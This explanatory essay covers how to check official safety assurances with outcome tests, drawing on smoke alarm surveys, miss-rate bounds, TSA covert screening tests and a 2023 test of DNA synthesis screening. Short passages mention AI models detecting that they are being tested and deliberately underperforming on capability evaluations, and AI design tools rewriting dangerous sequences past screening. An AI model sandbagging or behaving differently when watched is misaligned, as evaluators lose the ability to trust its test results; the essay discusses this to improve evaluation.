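# Outcome tests and official assurances of safety: how to check a claim that a risk is controlled

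## What an outcome test measures and how to read a detection rate

In an outcome test, testers present a protective system with the thing it should stop and count how often the system stops it. For example, inspectors try to carry mock bombs through airport checkpoints, and researchers ask AI models for help with weapons to see whether the models refuse. Such tests matter because the people in charge of a danger often declare that they have it under control. An assurance is a declaration of this kind by a responsible body, together with any evidence it offers. Governments, manufacturers and AI developers all give assurances.

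NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, holds in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that AI companies should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed, and keep proving it after release. It also reports a concern that requiring certification before release would favour the large firms already in the market. Someone still has to decide what would count as proof, whoever has to provide it.

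### Certificates, tests and incident records

Process evidence shows that rules, training, equipment or reviews are in place. An outcome test measures whether those safeguards stop the harm. The record of real incidents shows how they performed when nobody had arranged the danger. Household smoke alarms in the United States are a convenient example because all three kinds of evidence exist for them.

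The process evidence is a certificate, in which an independent body states that the product meets criteria fixed beforehand. UL (2024), a US organisation that writes safety standards, promises that alarms built to its newer standards will cope with both fast-moving and smouldering fires in polyurethane foam, "completely eliminating the guesswork" about which fire a home will have. A certificate like this is based on laboratory trials of the design, so it doesn't show whether the alarm on a particular ceiling has a battery.

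For the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), interviewers went door to door and tested 1,314 alarms in 985 households to find out how many worked. They sprayed canned smoke at each smoke alarm for three seconds from a foot or two away, then waited ten seconds. If the alarm stayed silent, they brushed it clean and sprayed again. They pressed the test button only after the smoke test. If an alarm sounded for the button but not for the smoke, they recorded it as inoperable because its sensor did not work.

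About 99% of households had a smoke alarm, but only 84% had a working alarm of any kind, smoke or carbon monoxide. Owners are poor judges of whether their alarms work. In UL's consumer survey, 94% of owners said all their alarms were definitely working. In the CPSC survey, 16% of the households that believed the same had at least one alarm that failed when interviewers first tested it.

Testing with canned smoke also has limits. A puff at arm's length does not reproduce a sofa smouldering in the next room, and no interviewer checked whether the alarm would wake a sleeping child. For carbon monoxide alarms, the interviewers pressed the test button and used no gas, so they did not establish whether the sensor would respond to the gas. The 84% figure is also partly an assumption, because about 13% of households had alarms that nobody tested, and the analysts divided these between working and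 not working in line with the results elsewhere. Only 6.9% of contact attempts ended in a completed survey, so the households that let interviewers in may differ from those that did not.

Records of real home fires have none of these artificial conditions. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) analysed fires from 2012 to 2016 for the National Fire Protection Association. In homes with alarms, the alarms operated in 88% of fires large enough to trigger them. Homes with no alarms accounted for 40% of the deaths, and homes where the alarms failed accounted for another 17%. The risk of dying in a reported fire was 54% lower in homes with working alarms. A later edition, announced in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024), puts the reduction at 60%.

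Those last two figures need careful reading, because people who keep their alarms in order may be careful in other ways. The record also covers only reported fires. If an alarm wakes someone in time to smother a pan fire with a lid, the fire department may never hear of it, and the record will miss that success. The worst problem is the delay, since there is no data on a new model of alarm until homes with it have caught fire. For a disaster that has never happened, the record is blank, which could be due to good luck as easily as to a good defence. Engineers in that position often write a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

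### Four rates

The detection rate is the share of threats presented that the system catches, and the miss rate is the share it fails to catch. If screeners stop 80 of 100 mock bombs, their detection rate is 80% and their miss rate is 20%.

A detection rate means little alone, because a checkpoint that stopped every passenger would catch every bomb. A tester also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags. A test made up entirely of threats cannot measure this. Coverage is the share of all relevant activity that the system examines. In the fire record, alarms were present in 74% of reported fires and operated in 88% of those big enough to set them off. If both figures hold for the same fires, an alarm sounded in roughly 65% of them.

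False alarms tend to cause misses because people disable alarms that sound too often. NFPA's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet*, with data from 2005 to 2009, attributes half of all smoke alarm failures in reported fires to missing or disconnected batteries, and lists nuisance alarms as the leading reason people disconnect them. Placement may explain some of these nuisance alarms. In the CPSC survey, 53% of the smoke alarms nearest a kitchen were within ten feet of the stove, closer than the recommended distance. An alarm that sounds whenever someone cooks can have an excellent detection rate when tested, then miss a fire a month later because someone has removed the battery.

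### How much a clean test proves

A system that catches every threat in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. The result only limits how high the true rate is likely to be. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for fellow surgeons who had performed a series of keyhole operations without a death, or without any complication, and claimed a rate of zero.

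Call the true miss rate p. The chance of a catch in one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n catches in a row is (1 − p)^n. With p at 5% and n at 59, that comes to 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A system that misses one threat in twenty would therefore get through 59 trials without a miss less than one time in twenty. Anyone who has watched a system do so can rule out miss rates of 5% or more at the customary 95% confidence. The general formula comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

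upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the highest miss rate still compatible with n clean trials. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small miss rate p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is close to 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend using 3/n for n above 30 and credit it to the statistician Hanley, whose 1983 paper is titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" With 10 clean trials, the exact bound is 26% and 3/n gives 30%. With 100, the two differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

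It takes 59 trials without a miss to support a miss rate under 5%, 299 for under 1%, and 2,995 for under 0.1%. A claim of less than one miss in a million would need about three million. If a system lets a single threat through in 59 trials, the bound rises from 5% to 7.8%. A tester who wants to allow for one miss and still claim less than 5% must plan 93 trials from the start. A miss doesn't prove that a system is bad, because a system with a true miss rate of only 1% will miss at least once in 59 trials about 45% of the time.

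O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, lists the formula's conditions: the trials must be independent, with two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Real tests easily break these conditions. For example, sending the same bag past the same officer 59 times is much closer to one trial than to 59. The bound also applies only to the type of threat tested, so a test with 59 metal knives does not support any claim about ceramic ones.

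Treating the bound as the likely value can also mislead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule's pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds and misleads them when they compare risks. If one detector has a perfect score after 59 trials and another has a perfect score after 299, their bounds are 5% and 1% only because the second was tested more times.

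*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that bounds chosen out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. It recommends a Bayesian estimate, which starts from what people already know about the system (the prior) and updates on the test. This starting point matters a lot when the test records no misses. After 59 clean trials, assuming that every miss rate is equally likely gives an average estimate of 1.6%, while another standard "neutral" assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.8%. The plain bound still has an advantage for checking somebody else's assurance, because the body that gives the assurance cannot lower the bound by choosing a convenient prior. The bound should be described as the highest miss rate that the test has not excluded.

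### Rare threats, gaps and repeated tries

A good detection rate can go with a poor defence, and three short sums show how.

Suppose a supplier screens a million orders, ten of them from people with harmful plans. Its system catches 95% of bad orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, so it will catch nine or ten bad orders and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,050 will be real. At ten minutes an alarm, staff will need about 1,700 hours to check them all, and they will be tempted to approve flagged orders without checking them properly. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag only about one in 105,000 harmless orders. Screening for rare threats therefore usually needs a second, more careful check of whatever the first one flags, and the second check must be tested too.

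The effect of incomplete coverage depends on whether someone can exploit the gaps. Suppose a system examines 80% of all traffic and catches 95% of the threats in that part. If threats are scattered at random, it catches 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of them. Fires are roughly like this, because where they start has little to do with which rooms have alarms. But if a smuggler knows which fifth of the traffic goes unexamined and sends everything that way, the system catches nothing, even though its detection rate for the traffic it examines is still 95%.

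Repetition is the remaining problem. At a miss rate of 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, but 20 independent attempts all fail only 0.95^20 of the time, which is 36%. At least one gets through 64% of the time. The same sum shows what the clean tests above are worth against someone who can try 20 times:

| Clean trials | Miss rate supported | Chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds, if the miss rate is at that limit |
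|---|---|---|
| 59 | under 5% | 64% |
| 299 | under 1% | 18% |
| 2,995 | under 0.1% | 2% |

These figures assume that a failed attempt does not harm the attacker or teach them anything. Where the first failure ends in arrest, the defender is much better off than the table shows. Where attackers can try anonymously and without penalty, the defender may be worse off, because an adaptive adversary can study the defence and change approach until something works. After a success, such an adversary has no reason to go back to independent tries, because the same method will probably work again.

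### Choices in the design of a test

Two honest teams can test the same system and get different detection rates. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, had headquarters staff and local airport staff run the same scenarios as covert tests, which are outcome tests whose subjects do not know they are being tested. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the results. It covers about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In each of three six-month periods, the local teams recorded higher detection rates at checkpoints than the headquarters teams did, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy data.

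It matters who runs the test, in this case largely because it affected who knew about it. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the local test coordinator standing at the checkpoint during a test and learned that this was routine. At another, a screener told them that officers often recognised a test because the airport used the same bag every time. A separate TSA office, called Inspection, was more careful. Its teams told the airport's security director only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after the first round, because once officers at one checkpoint know about a test, there is no reliable way to stop the others from finding out. Secrecy is even harder when testing an AI model, because the model itself may detect the test (researchers call this evaluation awareness).

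The choice of threats depends on what the tester wants to learn. Inspection picked airports at random because it wanted to describe screening nationwide, which requires a random sample. A tester may instead look for the weakest point. TSA's *News & Happenings* describes covert testing as a way to probe for vulnerabilities and "not a test of how good our officers are". Such a search can quickly find a fatal flaw, but it would be wrong to read its detection rate as an average, because the testers deliberately chose the hardest cases. The opposite error is to choose threats for convenience and then quote the result as protection against the worst ones. GAO criticised TSA's Security Operations office, which ran the paired tests, for choosing scenarios largely on professional judgement when the agency already had a formal assessment of the most likely threats.

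The tester's skill is easy to overlook because an unskilled tester makes the system look good. About 80 local teams built their own mock bombs, partly from materials they bought themselves, and TSA officials conceded that differences in construction could make a device easier or harder to find. In AI testing, the tester's skill may determine the whole result. Developers commonly test whether a model can do something dangerous by giving it related, safer tasks, and they treat failure at those tasks as a sign of safety. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this approach. The evaluators must have thought of every relevant route to harm. A model that fails the substitute task must be unable to do the dangerous one in another way. And the evaluators must have found everything the model can do, for instance by training it further or by testing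 a version without its safety training.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers could perhaps justify these assumptions for human misuse, since experts can try to anticipate what human attackers would attempt. They see no current way to justify assuming full elicitation when the worry is an AI system acting on its own, because the system might find routes that no human thought of or deliberately do badly on the test. They still want the evaluations done, but they object to calling a model safe based on a clean result whose assumptions nobody has defended.

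The tester must also define failure before the first trial, because the definition can change the result. In the smoke alarm survey, 79% of the alarms tested worked at once, 13% worked after the interviewer dealt with a missing or dead battery, and 9% did not work at all. Someone who wants to know whether the household would have heard an alarm last night should use 79% as the success rate. A manufacturer defending the product could count every alarm that eventually worked, 1,189 of the 1,314, and argue for about 90%. Either definition is fair if it is chosen before the results are known. TSA's Inspection office requires its staff to write down in advance which results they will exclude, such as those from an officer who has already met the same test item, so that nobody can drop inconvenient data later. It also requires a confidence interval with every detection rate.

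Publication matters as much as any of this, because a body that can withhold bad results can repeat a test until it gets a good one. Suppose that a system misses 5% of threats. A single test of 59 trials has a 4.8% chance of showing no misses. If the owner runs ten such tests, the chance that at least one shows no misses is 39%, and a reader who sees only that one will draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine result. There can be better reasons for secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security classified TSA's detection rates, presumably because attackers could use them, so GAO could tell the public that one set of rates was higher than the other but not what either of them was. This secrecy offers real protection, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

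### When the rate becomes a target

A detection rate begins to lose its value as a measurement once people's budgets or careers depend on it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. Staff practise the scenarios in the test and neglect the others. Managers prefer easier test items or find reasons to discount a failure. The rate then rises without any improvement in protection, and readers can't tell this from the published figure.

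This can happen without fraud. Every quarter, TSA reported its local detection rates to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, as a measure of screener performance. GAO found these same rates too high to trust for checkpoints. It pointed to lapses in secrecy and uneven test items, and did not claim that the reporting had caused them. Still, an official whose good figures go to the budget office has little reason to make the tests harder, for example by buying a new bag.

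In fiscal year 2018 TSA added the gap between local and headquarters rates to the annual evaluations of its airport and regional directors, so that a director gained nothing from a high local rate unless headquarters testers found the same. This is a better incentive, though a director could also narrow the gap by warning screeners when the headquarters testers arrive. The gap generally narrowed in the first half of that year but remained above the limit. In October 2018 TSA told the budget office that it was reviewing the quality of the test results behind its performance measure and expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

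## Airport security: covert tests of passenger screening

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, keeps detection rates secret, so the best-known figure for airport checkpoints came from a leak. In 2015 auditors from the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, posed as passengers and tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons through security. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported for ABC News in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015) that the auditors succeeded in 67 of 70 tests. CNN reported that officials had confirmed the figure, in a story CBS 58 reprinted as *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. In one test an auditor set off the metal detector, and the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

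### Three catches in 70

Screeners detected the threat in 3 of 70 tests, or 4.3%. The 95% interval, calculated with the same binomial method as the bounds for clean tests, runs from about 0.9% to 12%. Bad luck alone is therefore a poor explanation. If screeners had been catching one threat in five, they would have done this badly or worse in about one of every 6,000 such rounds.

The interval accounts only for chance, and nobody has published how the auditors chose the airports, what they carried in each test or where they hid it. Press accounts disagree about the number of airports. ABC News wrote of dozens, and CBS News' *Noem and DHS watchdog feuding over classified airport security risk report* gives 15. The inspector general at the time, Roth (2015), in *TSA: Security Gaps*, told a House committee that there were eight, of different sizes, including some with private screeners. His figure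 is the most reliable because his office ran the tests. With eight airports, there were about nine tests at each. If screeners at the same airport share habits, those tests are not fully independent, and the true interval may be wider. This is less of a concern because Roth also said that the results were consistent across every airport.

A tip-off, the usual weakness of covert tests, cannot explain the result, because a warning makes screeners look better than they are. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that TSA officials gave such a warning during an earlier inspector general test of access to secure airport areas. They sent field staff the testers' methods and a description of one tester.

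### Whether the figure misleads

A DHS spokesperson replied that such numbers "never look good out of context". Officials have cited the skill of the testers and the other layers of security around the checkpoint as context.

The argument about skill dates from 2013, when John Pistole, then head of TSA, told Congress that the agency's red teams (testers who play the attacker) were "super terrorists". He said they knew the screening rules and could hide things in ways the best real terrorists could not. A test by such people would not show how often screeners catch ordinary offenders, such as a traveller with a forgotten pocketknife. But Roth said the 2015 testers were auditors "without any special knowledge or training". They may still have known more than a stranger, since their office had tested TSA several times before.

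The results would have refuted the claim that matters most to passengers even if the testers had been experts. A checkpoint exists partly to stop people who are trying to get past it, so a claim of reliable detection has to hold for them. If testers get through 67 times out of 70, that claim is false, even if screeners find many pocketknives on other passengers.

DHS's argument that screening is only one layer of security is better. The other layers it listed were intelligence work, watchlists, dogs, air marshals, armed pilots and reinforced cockpit doors. An auditor with a fake bomb is not on a watchlist, has no accomplices for an intelligence agency to overhear and never meets an air marshal. The 96% miss rate is therefore not the chance that a real plot would succeed. Roth went too far when he told Congress that his tests accurately reflected "the totality of aviation security", because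 checkpoint tests don't measure layers such as cockpit doors.

But DHS gave no detection rates for the other layers, and their existence does not make the checkpoint itself effective. Suppose the other layers stop half of all plots and the checkpoint independently catches 4.3% of the rest. The whole system then stops about 52%, which is about two percentage points more than it would without the checkpoint. The other layers are also weak against some attackers. Roth pointed out that 17 of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001 were unknown to the intelligence agencies, although he credited intelligence with foiling the 2006 plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives.

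Roth told another House panel that the result did not surprise TSA because its internal tests had shown much the same, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. Screeners had done better on the agency's local tests. According to GAO, they did worse when a contractor repeated those tests in 2015, and TSA concluded that its earlier local results had probably overstated performance.

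### The second round, in 2017

The inspector general's auditors tested checkpoints again two years later. The public summary (DHS Office of Inspector General, 2017) reports weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures, and mentions eight recommendations, but gives no figures. The only figure came from one unnamed source, who told ABC News that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. In the Fortune article *TSA Airport Checks Are 'Disturbingly' Bad at Spotting Weapons*, Bach (2017) called this an improvement on the 95% failure rate in 2015.

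Screening may have improved between 2015 and 2017, but the two figures are not enough to establish this because the number of tests in 2017 is not public. If screeners caught 2 threats in 10, the 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 2.5% to 56%, which includes the 2015 rate. If they caught 20 in 100, it would run from about 13% to 29%, just above the entire 2015 interval.

Even a large number of tests would not be enough to measure a trend. If the auditors carried more guns and fewer explosives in 2017, or hid them less well, the detection rate could have risen without any change in screening. Testers need to use the same items, hidden the same way, at comparable airports each time. Outsiders do not know whether the auditors did so.

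### TSA's tests of its own screeners

TSA runs far more covert tests than the inspector general does. GAO's 2019 audit examined how TSA chose which threats to test, whether its results were sound, and what it did about the weaknesses it found.

The tests left out many of the threats TSA had identified. Its 2016 risk assessment described 20 possible attacks through PreCheck lanes, where travellers whom TSA considers low-risk get lighter screening. For fiscal year 2017, the Security Operations office, which ran the paired local and headquarters tests, used 30 scenarios, only one of which involved a PreCheck lane. Screeners could have passed the other 29 without showing that PreCheck lanes were safe.

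The Inspection office based its scenarios on current intelligence and required each to be one that would kill people if it were real. For one scenario in fiscal year 2016, its staff ran 280 tests at larger airports with assembled explosive devices in carry-on bags. If the tests were independent, that is enough to estimate a detection rate to within about six percentage points. The office generally did not spend its limited resources on well-known weaknesses. This is sensible for a team looking for new ones, but it means a known weakness can persist without anyone measuring it.

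To judge whether the results were sound, GAO's auditors had the gap between local and headquarters rates and their own observations. They watched three local tests, and screeners passed all of them. They also watched 19 headquarters tests and saw "numerous" failures (the exact number is classified). Three passes are weak evidence, because by the formula for clean tests they are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. The thousands of paired results are much stronger evidence that the local checkpoint rates were too high. For checked baggage, the local and headquarters rates agreed within TSA's limit.

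TSA's records of why screeners failed were also unreliable. After each failure, the tester had to decide whether the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly or did not think it important enough. Headquarters testers told GAO that they picked one of these causes by default once they had ruled out the other two. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong remedy, because a screener who knows the procedure and skips it probably doesn't need more training in it. GAO had already complained in 2008 that Inspection did not systematically record the causes of failures. TSA answered that failures can be complex and that it typically recorded a more detailed explanation.

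TSA was slow to fix what its testers found. Between 2015 and September 2018, Inspection submitted nine weaknesses to an agency-wide process for resolving them, which resolved none. Two years after Inspection submitted one weakness, an office closed it by changing its own policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and three of them had waited at least four months for anyone to take charge. Only three of the nine directly concerned the screening of passengers or checked bags, and TSA had taken interim measures against some of them.

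A committee closes a case when it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and Inspection tests the remedy afterwards only in some cases. Without that test, closure is evidence that the process was followed, but it doesn't prove that the weakness is gone.

TSA did better with carry-on bags, where it measured the benefit of a fix before declaring the problem addressed. Covert tests had shown that X-ray operators struggled to recognise some kinds of object. In 2016 the agency tried new procedures at many airports, including putting electronics larger than a phone in separate bins. Detection improved, and TSA then adopted the procedures nationwide.

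### After the 2019 audit

TSA accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations. GAO closed the first, on documenting how testers choose scenarios, after TSA supplied papers explaining its methods. In response to the second, TSA began basing its local test scenarios on its risk assessments.

The recommendations on data quality led to a larger change. TSA reviewed its covert tests and found that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. In December 2018 it stopped using the headquarters tests to check the local ones, and in March 2020 it introduced Index Testing, which tracks detection rates for certain threat items over time at selected airports. This could show whether detection rates are rising or falling, but passengers cannot see them.

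The inspector general's auditors also audited checked baggage screening again. The title of their public summary, DHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022), gives the main result, but the figures are again secret.

DHS gave a new assurance on July 8, 2025, when it stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes. The requirement had been introduced in 2006 because a passenger tried in 2001 to detonate explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight to the United States. DHS said that its "cutting-edge technological advancements and multi-layered security approach" would maintain security without it, according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its 'shoes-on' policy* (2026). The inspector general's auditors then ran covert tests at checkpoints. Their report is classified, but CBS News learned that they had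 found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively.

If that account is right, the outcome test contradicts the assurance. No detection rate has leaked, so how badly the scanners did is unknown. DHS responded that it was confident in its layers of security and that TSA had carried out over 1,000 red team tests within the past year, according to CBS News. That figure counts how often TSA looked for weaknesses. To judge how well screeners protect people, we would also need to know how many mock threats they caught.

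Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, also testified under oath that all the report's recommendations had been implemented. On March 4, 2026, the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to TSA that his office had received no written or oral evidence of this. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that his auditors still counted the recommendations as "open and unresolved". In April, Tammy Duckworth, the senior Democrat on the Senate's aviation subcommittee, demanded that TSA withdraw the new shoe policy immediately.

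### What secrecy protects

Even Roth, who accused TSA of sweeping problems under the rug, told Congress that it "justifiably" classified his results. An attacker could use a list of detection rates by item and hiding place to decide what to carry and where to put it. An overall rate reveals much less, although a very low one might encourage somebody to try. In the 2015 leak, the detail about the bomb taped to the auditor's back was probably more useful to an attacker than the figure of 67 out of 70.

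Secret test results can also lead to repairs if people with the authority to order them see the results. Within 24 hours of receiving the auditors' preliminary findings in 2015, Jeh Johnson, then the homeland security secretary, summoned TSA's leaders and ordered a plan of action. Some of the changes were in place before ABC News published its story. Publicity may have added pressure, because on the day the story appeared Johnson announced that he was reassigning TSA's acting head.

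Restricting access to test results may keep a weakness from attackers, but it also delays the repair. In 2025 DHS raised a key finding to Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News. Cuffari's auditors then could not discuss the problem with the agency responsible for fixing it, and their requests to lift the restriction went unanswered. Senator Chuck Grassley said that GAO, whose staff had audited the classified test results in 2019, could not obtain the report for its own review.

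DHS could tell the public more without publishing detection rates. In 2014 the inspector general's office disclosed that checked baggage screening had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million in spending. GAO published the number of unresolved weaknesses and how long they had been open. Neither disclosure would help anyone hide a bomb. An office with access to the classified results could regularly publish similar statements about checkpoints, so that passengers would know whether screening had improved since 2015.

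## DNA synthesis: test orders for fragments of a pandemic virus

Companies called providers make DNA to order. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the provider manufactures the DNA and ships it. Researchers use it to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a think-tank essay by staff of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. Many people have a legitimate reason to buy part of a virus's genome, whereas nobody has a legitimate reason to carry a bomb through an airport checkpoint. Providers must therefore separate the rare dangerous buyer from customers who may want the same DNA.

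Providers screen both orders and customers. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert reviews any match. Staff check who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a plausible use for the DNA. Customer checks are the expensive part. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A provider that skips the checks saves this money and doesn't have to turn customers away.

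*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol. The 2017 version commits members to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research". Members hold an estimated share of about 80% of the world market. The resulting assurance is that most synthetic DNA comes from companies that check what they sell and to whom.

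Most of the support for this assurance was process evidence. In 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, reported that providers widely followed the US government's voluntary guidance. The consortium also gave new members a set of test sequences to try on their software. But *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* points out that the guidance set no standard of accuracy and that each company kept the details of its system private. Outsiders therefore could not tell how often the screening worked.

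### The orders of October 2023

The Guardian had tried an outcome test in 2006. A reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London, after consulting scientists about how to make it as harmless as possible. A single purchase can show that screening sometimes fails, but not how often.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran a much larger test in October 2023. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 providers. The virus is a "select agent", a pathogen or toxin whose possession and transfer the US government restricts. Esvelt (2024) told a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* that the buyer gave a false name, falsely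 claimed to work for an organisation that runs no laboratory experiments, and had no connection with influenza research.

A provider failed the test if it shipped the fragments, and 36 of the 38 did. Together they sent enough DNA to make the virus three times over. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) adds that 12 of the 13 consortium members tested shipped the fragments. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof that the work had biosafety approval.

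IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis providers worldwide. If the 38 companies tested were a random sample of providers, which they may not have been, the 95% interval for the share that would not have shipped runs from 0.6% to 18%. Of the 13 consortium members, 12 shipped (92%), compared with 24 of the 25 non-members (96%). With so few members, the test could have missed a real but moderate advantage, since the interval for the share of members that would not have shipped extends to 36%. Still, nothing in the result suggests that a buyer with bad intentions would have had much more trouble with a member than with a non-member.

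Every order in the test was a threat, so the test could not measure false alarms. It also could not show whether a company that shipped had missed the match or had noticed it and judged the order harmless. The testers had a stake in the subject, because MIT's Media Lab, where Esvelt works, had launched its own screening system in 2019, though the system is free. That stake could have influenced how the team described the result, but not how many companies shipped.

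### Failed screening or missing rules

The team concluded that nearly all the screening then in use "failed to reject lightly disguised orders", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *MIT researchers ordered and combined parts of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus*. Disguising the orders was fair, because a terrorist is unlikely to label an order honestly.

The other reading is that the providers did nothing wrong under the rules they had. Esvelt told the Senate that everything his team and the companies did was "perfectly legal". The law restricted the virus, but anyone could buy fragments of it. No provider could see what the customer had ordered elsewhere, and no authority existed to tell providers which researchers were legitimate. The government's guidance did not help much either, because the version that advised providers to consider whether several orders might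 together amount to something dangerous came out in the same month as the test. On this reading, the test exposed a gap in the rules, and an auditor who checked only for legal compliance would have passed all 38 providers.

The companies broke no law, but the consortium had promised more than the law required. If a member's software recognised the sequence, the protocol called for a closer look at the customer, who claimed to work somewhere that does no experiments. Staff could have questioned the order on that basis without knowing about orders placed with other companies. If the software did not recognise the sequence, order screening failed instead. Members could reply that they understood their promise to cover only DNA controlled by law, which excluded these fragments. In that case, the promise protected the public less than most readers would assume.

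The gap in the rules better explains the 24 shipments from the 25 companies outside the consortium. The protocol did not bind these companies, and some may not have screened orders at all. Their shipments do not break the consortium's promise, but they show how little the promise could achieve while other companies were free to ignore it.

The two readings call for different remedies. If screening failed, providers can fix it themselves with better software, more careful customer checks and repeated tests. If the rules failed, better software will change little, because a provider that flags a fragment may still sell it, and a competitor may sell it if the first provider refuses. That would require a law on who may buy such fragments, an authority to approve buyers, and some way to compare orders between companies. The geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to compare orders in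 2004, and IFP reports that 22 years later, early efforts to build one have begun.

In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt argues that providers should screen all orders and ship hazardous sequences only to researchers whose work a biosafety authority has approved. This requires both kinds of repair: software that recognises hazardous sequences, and a rule that stops providers from shipping them without approval.

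### Stress tests and AI-redesigned proteins

Choosing between these remedies requires knowing where in the process an order slipped through. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research organisation separate from the industry consortium, designed its stress tests of 2024 and 2025 to find out. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes customers with different attributes who order sequences of varying risk through ordinary sales channels. If a company ships a dangerous sequence to a university virologist but not to a stranger, its customer screening is probably working. If it ships to both without asking questions, the testers can check next whether it recognises the sequence. EBRC planned to brief providers and officials from an anonymised report, so that companies could correct mistakes without public embarrassment.

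IFP's writers worked with EBRC on one of these tests and reviewed evidence from two others, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They say none of the three has been published, partly to avoid disclosing particular weaknesses. They acknowledge a heated debate about the MIT test's method, but maintain that the unpublished studies confirm its general finding and that some companies that claim to screen orders do not screen them well enough.

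This support is weaker than it may appear. IFP's writers work at Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for mandatory screening and helped pay for the EBRC tests. Without the number of orders, the share that shipped or the types of customer, outsiders can't judge how bad "inadequate" is or whether providers have improved since 2023. As with airport checkpoints, an industry-wide rate would help an attacker much less than a list of what each company missed.

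In October 2025 *Science* published a study of a different weakness, which is that screening software mostly looks for resemblance to known threats. The study found that AI protein-design tools from about 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that the software no longer detected them. Developers have since updated the software.

A missed sequence is dangerous only if the redesigned protein still works. IFP reports that when researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, these did not reliably keep their function. The software therefore missed a smaller share of working threats than of redesigned sequences overall. But a few harmless proteins are weak evidence, and newer design tools may do better. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that many current screening protocols may become inadequate as AI agents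 improve, unless the protocols are updated further. A detection rate from 2025 applies only to the design tools used in that test, so testers will have to repeat the test as the tools improve.

### US rules in late 2026

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI directed the Department of Homeland Security to develop a way to stress-test providers' screening, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to work out specifications. Neither agency had done so when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

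The order did produce a 2024 framework under which researchers with federal money could buy DNA only from providers that declared they complied with it. Such a declaration is an assurance, not a test. The rule was due to take effect in April 2025, but in May a new executive order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's official notice, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

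The replacement came on November 5, 2026, 15 months after its deadline. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from it for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

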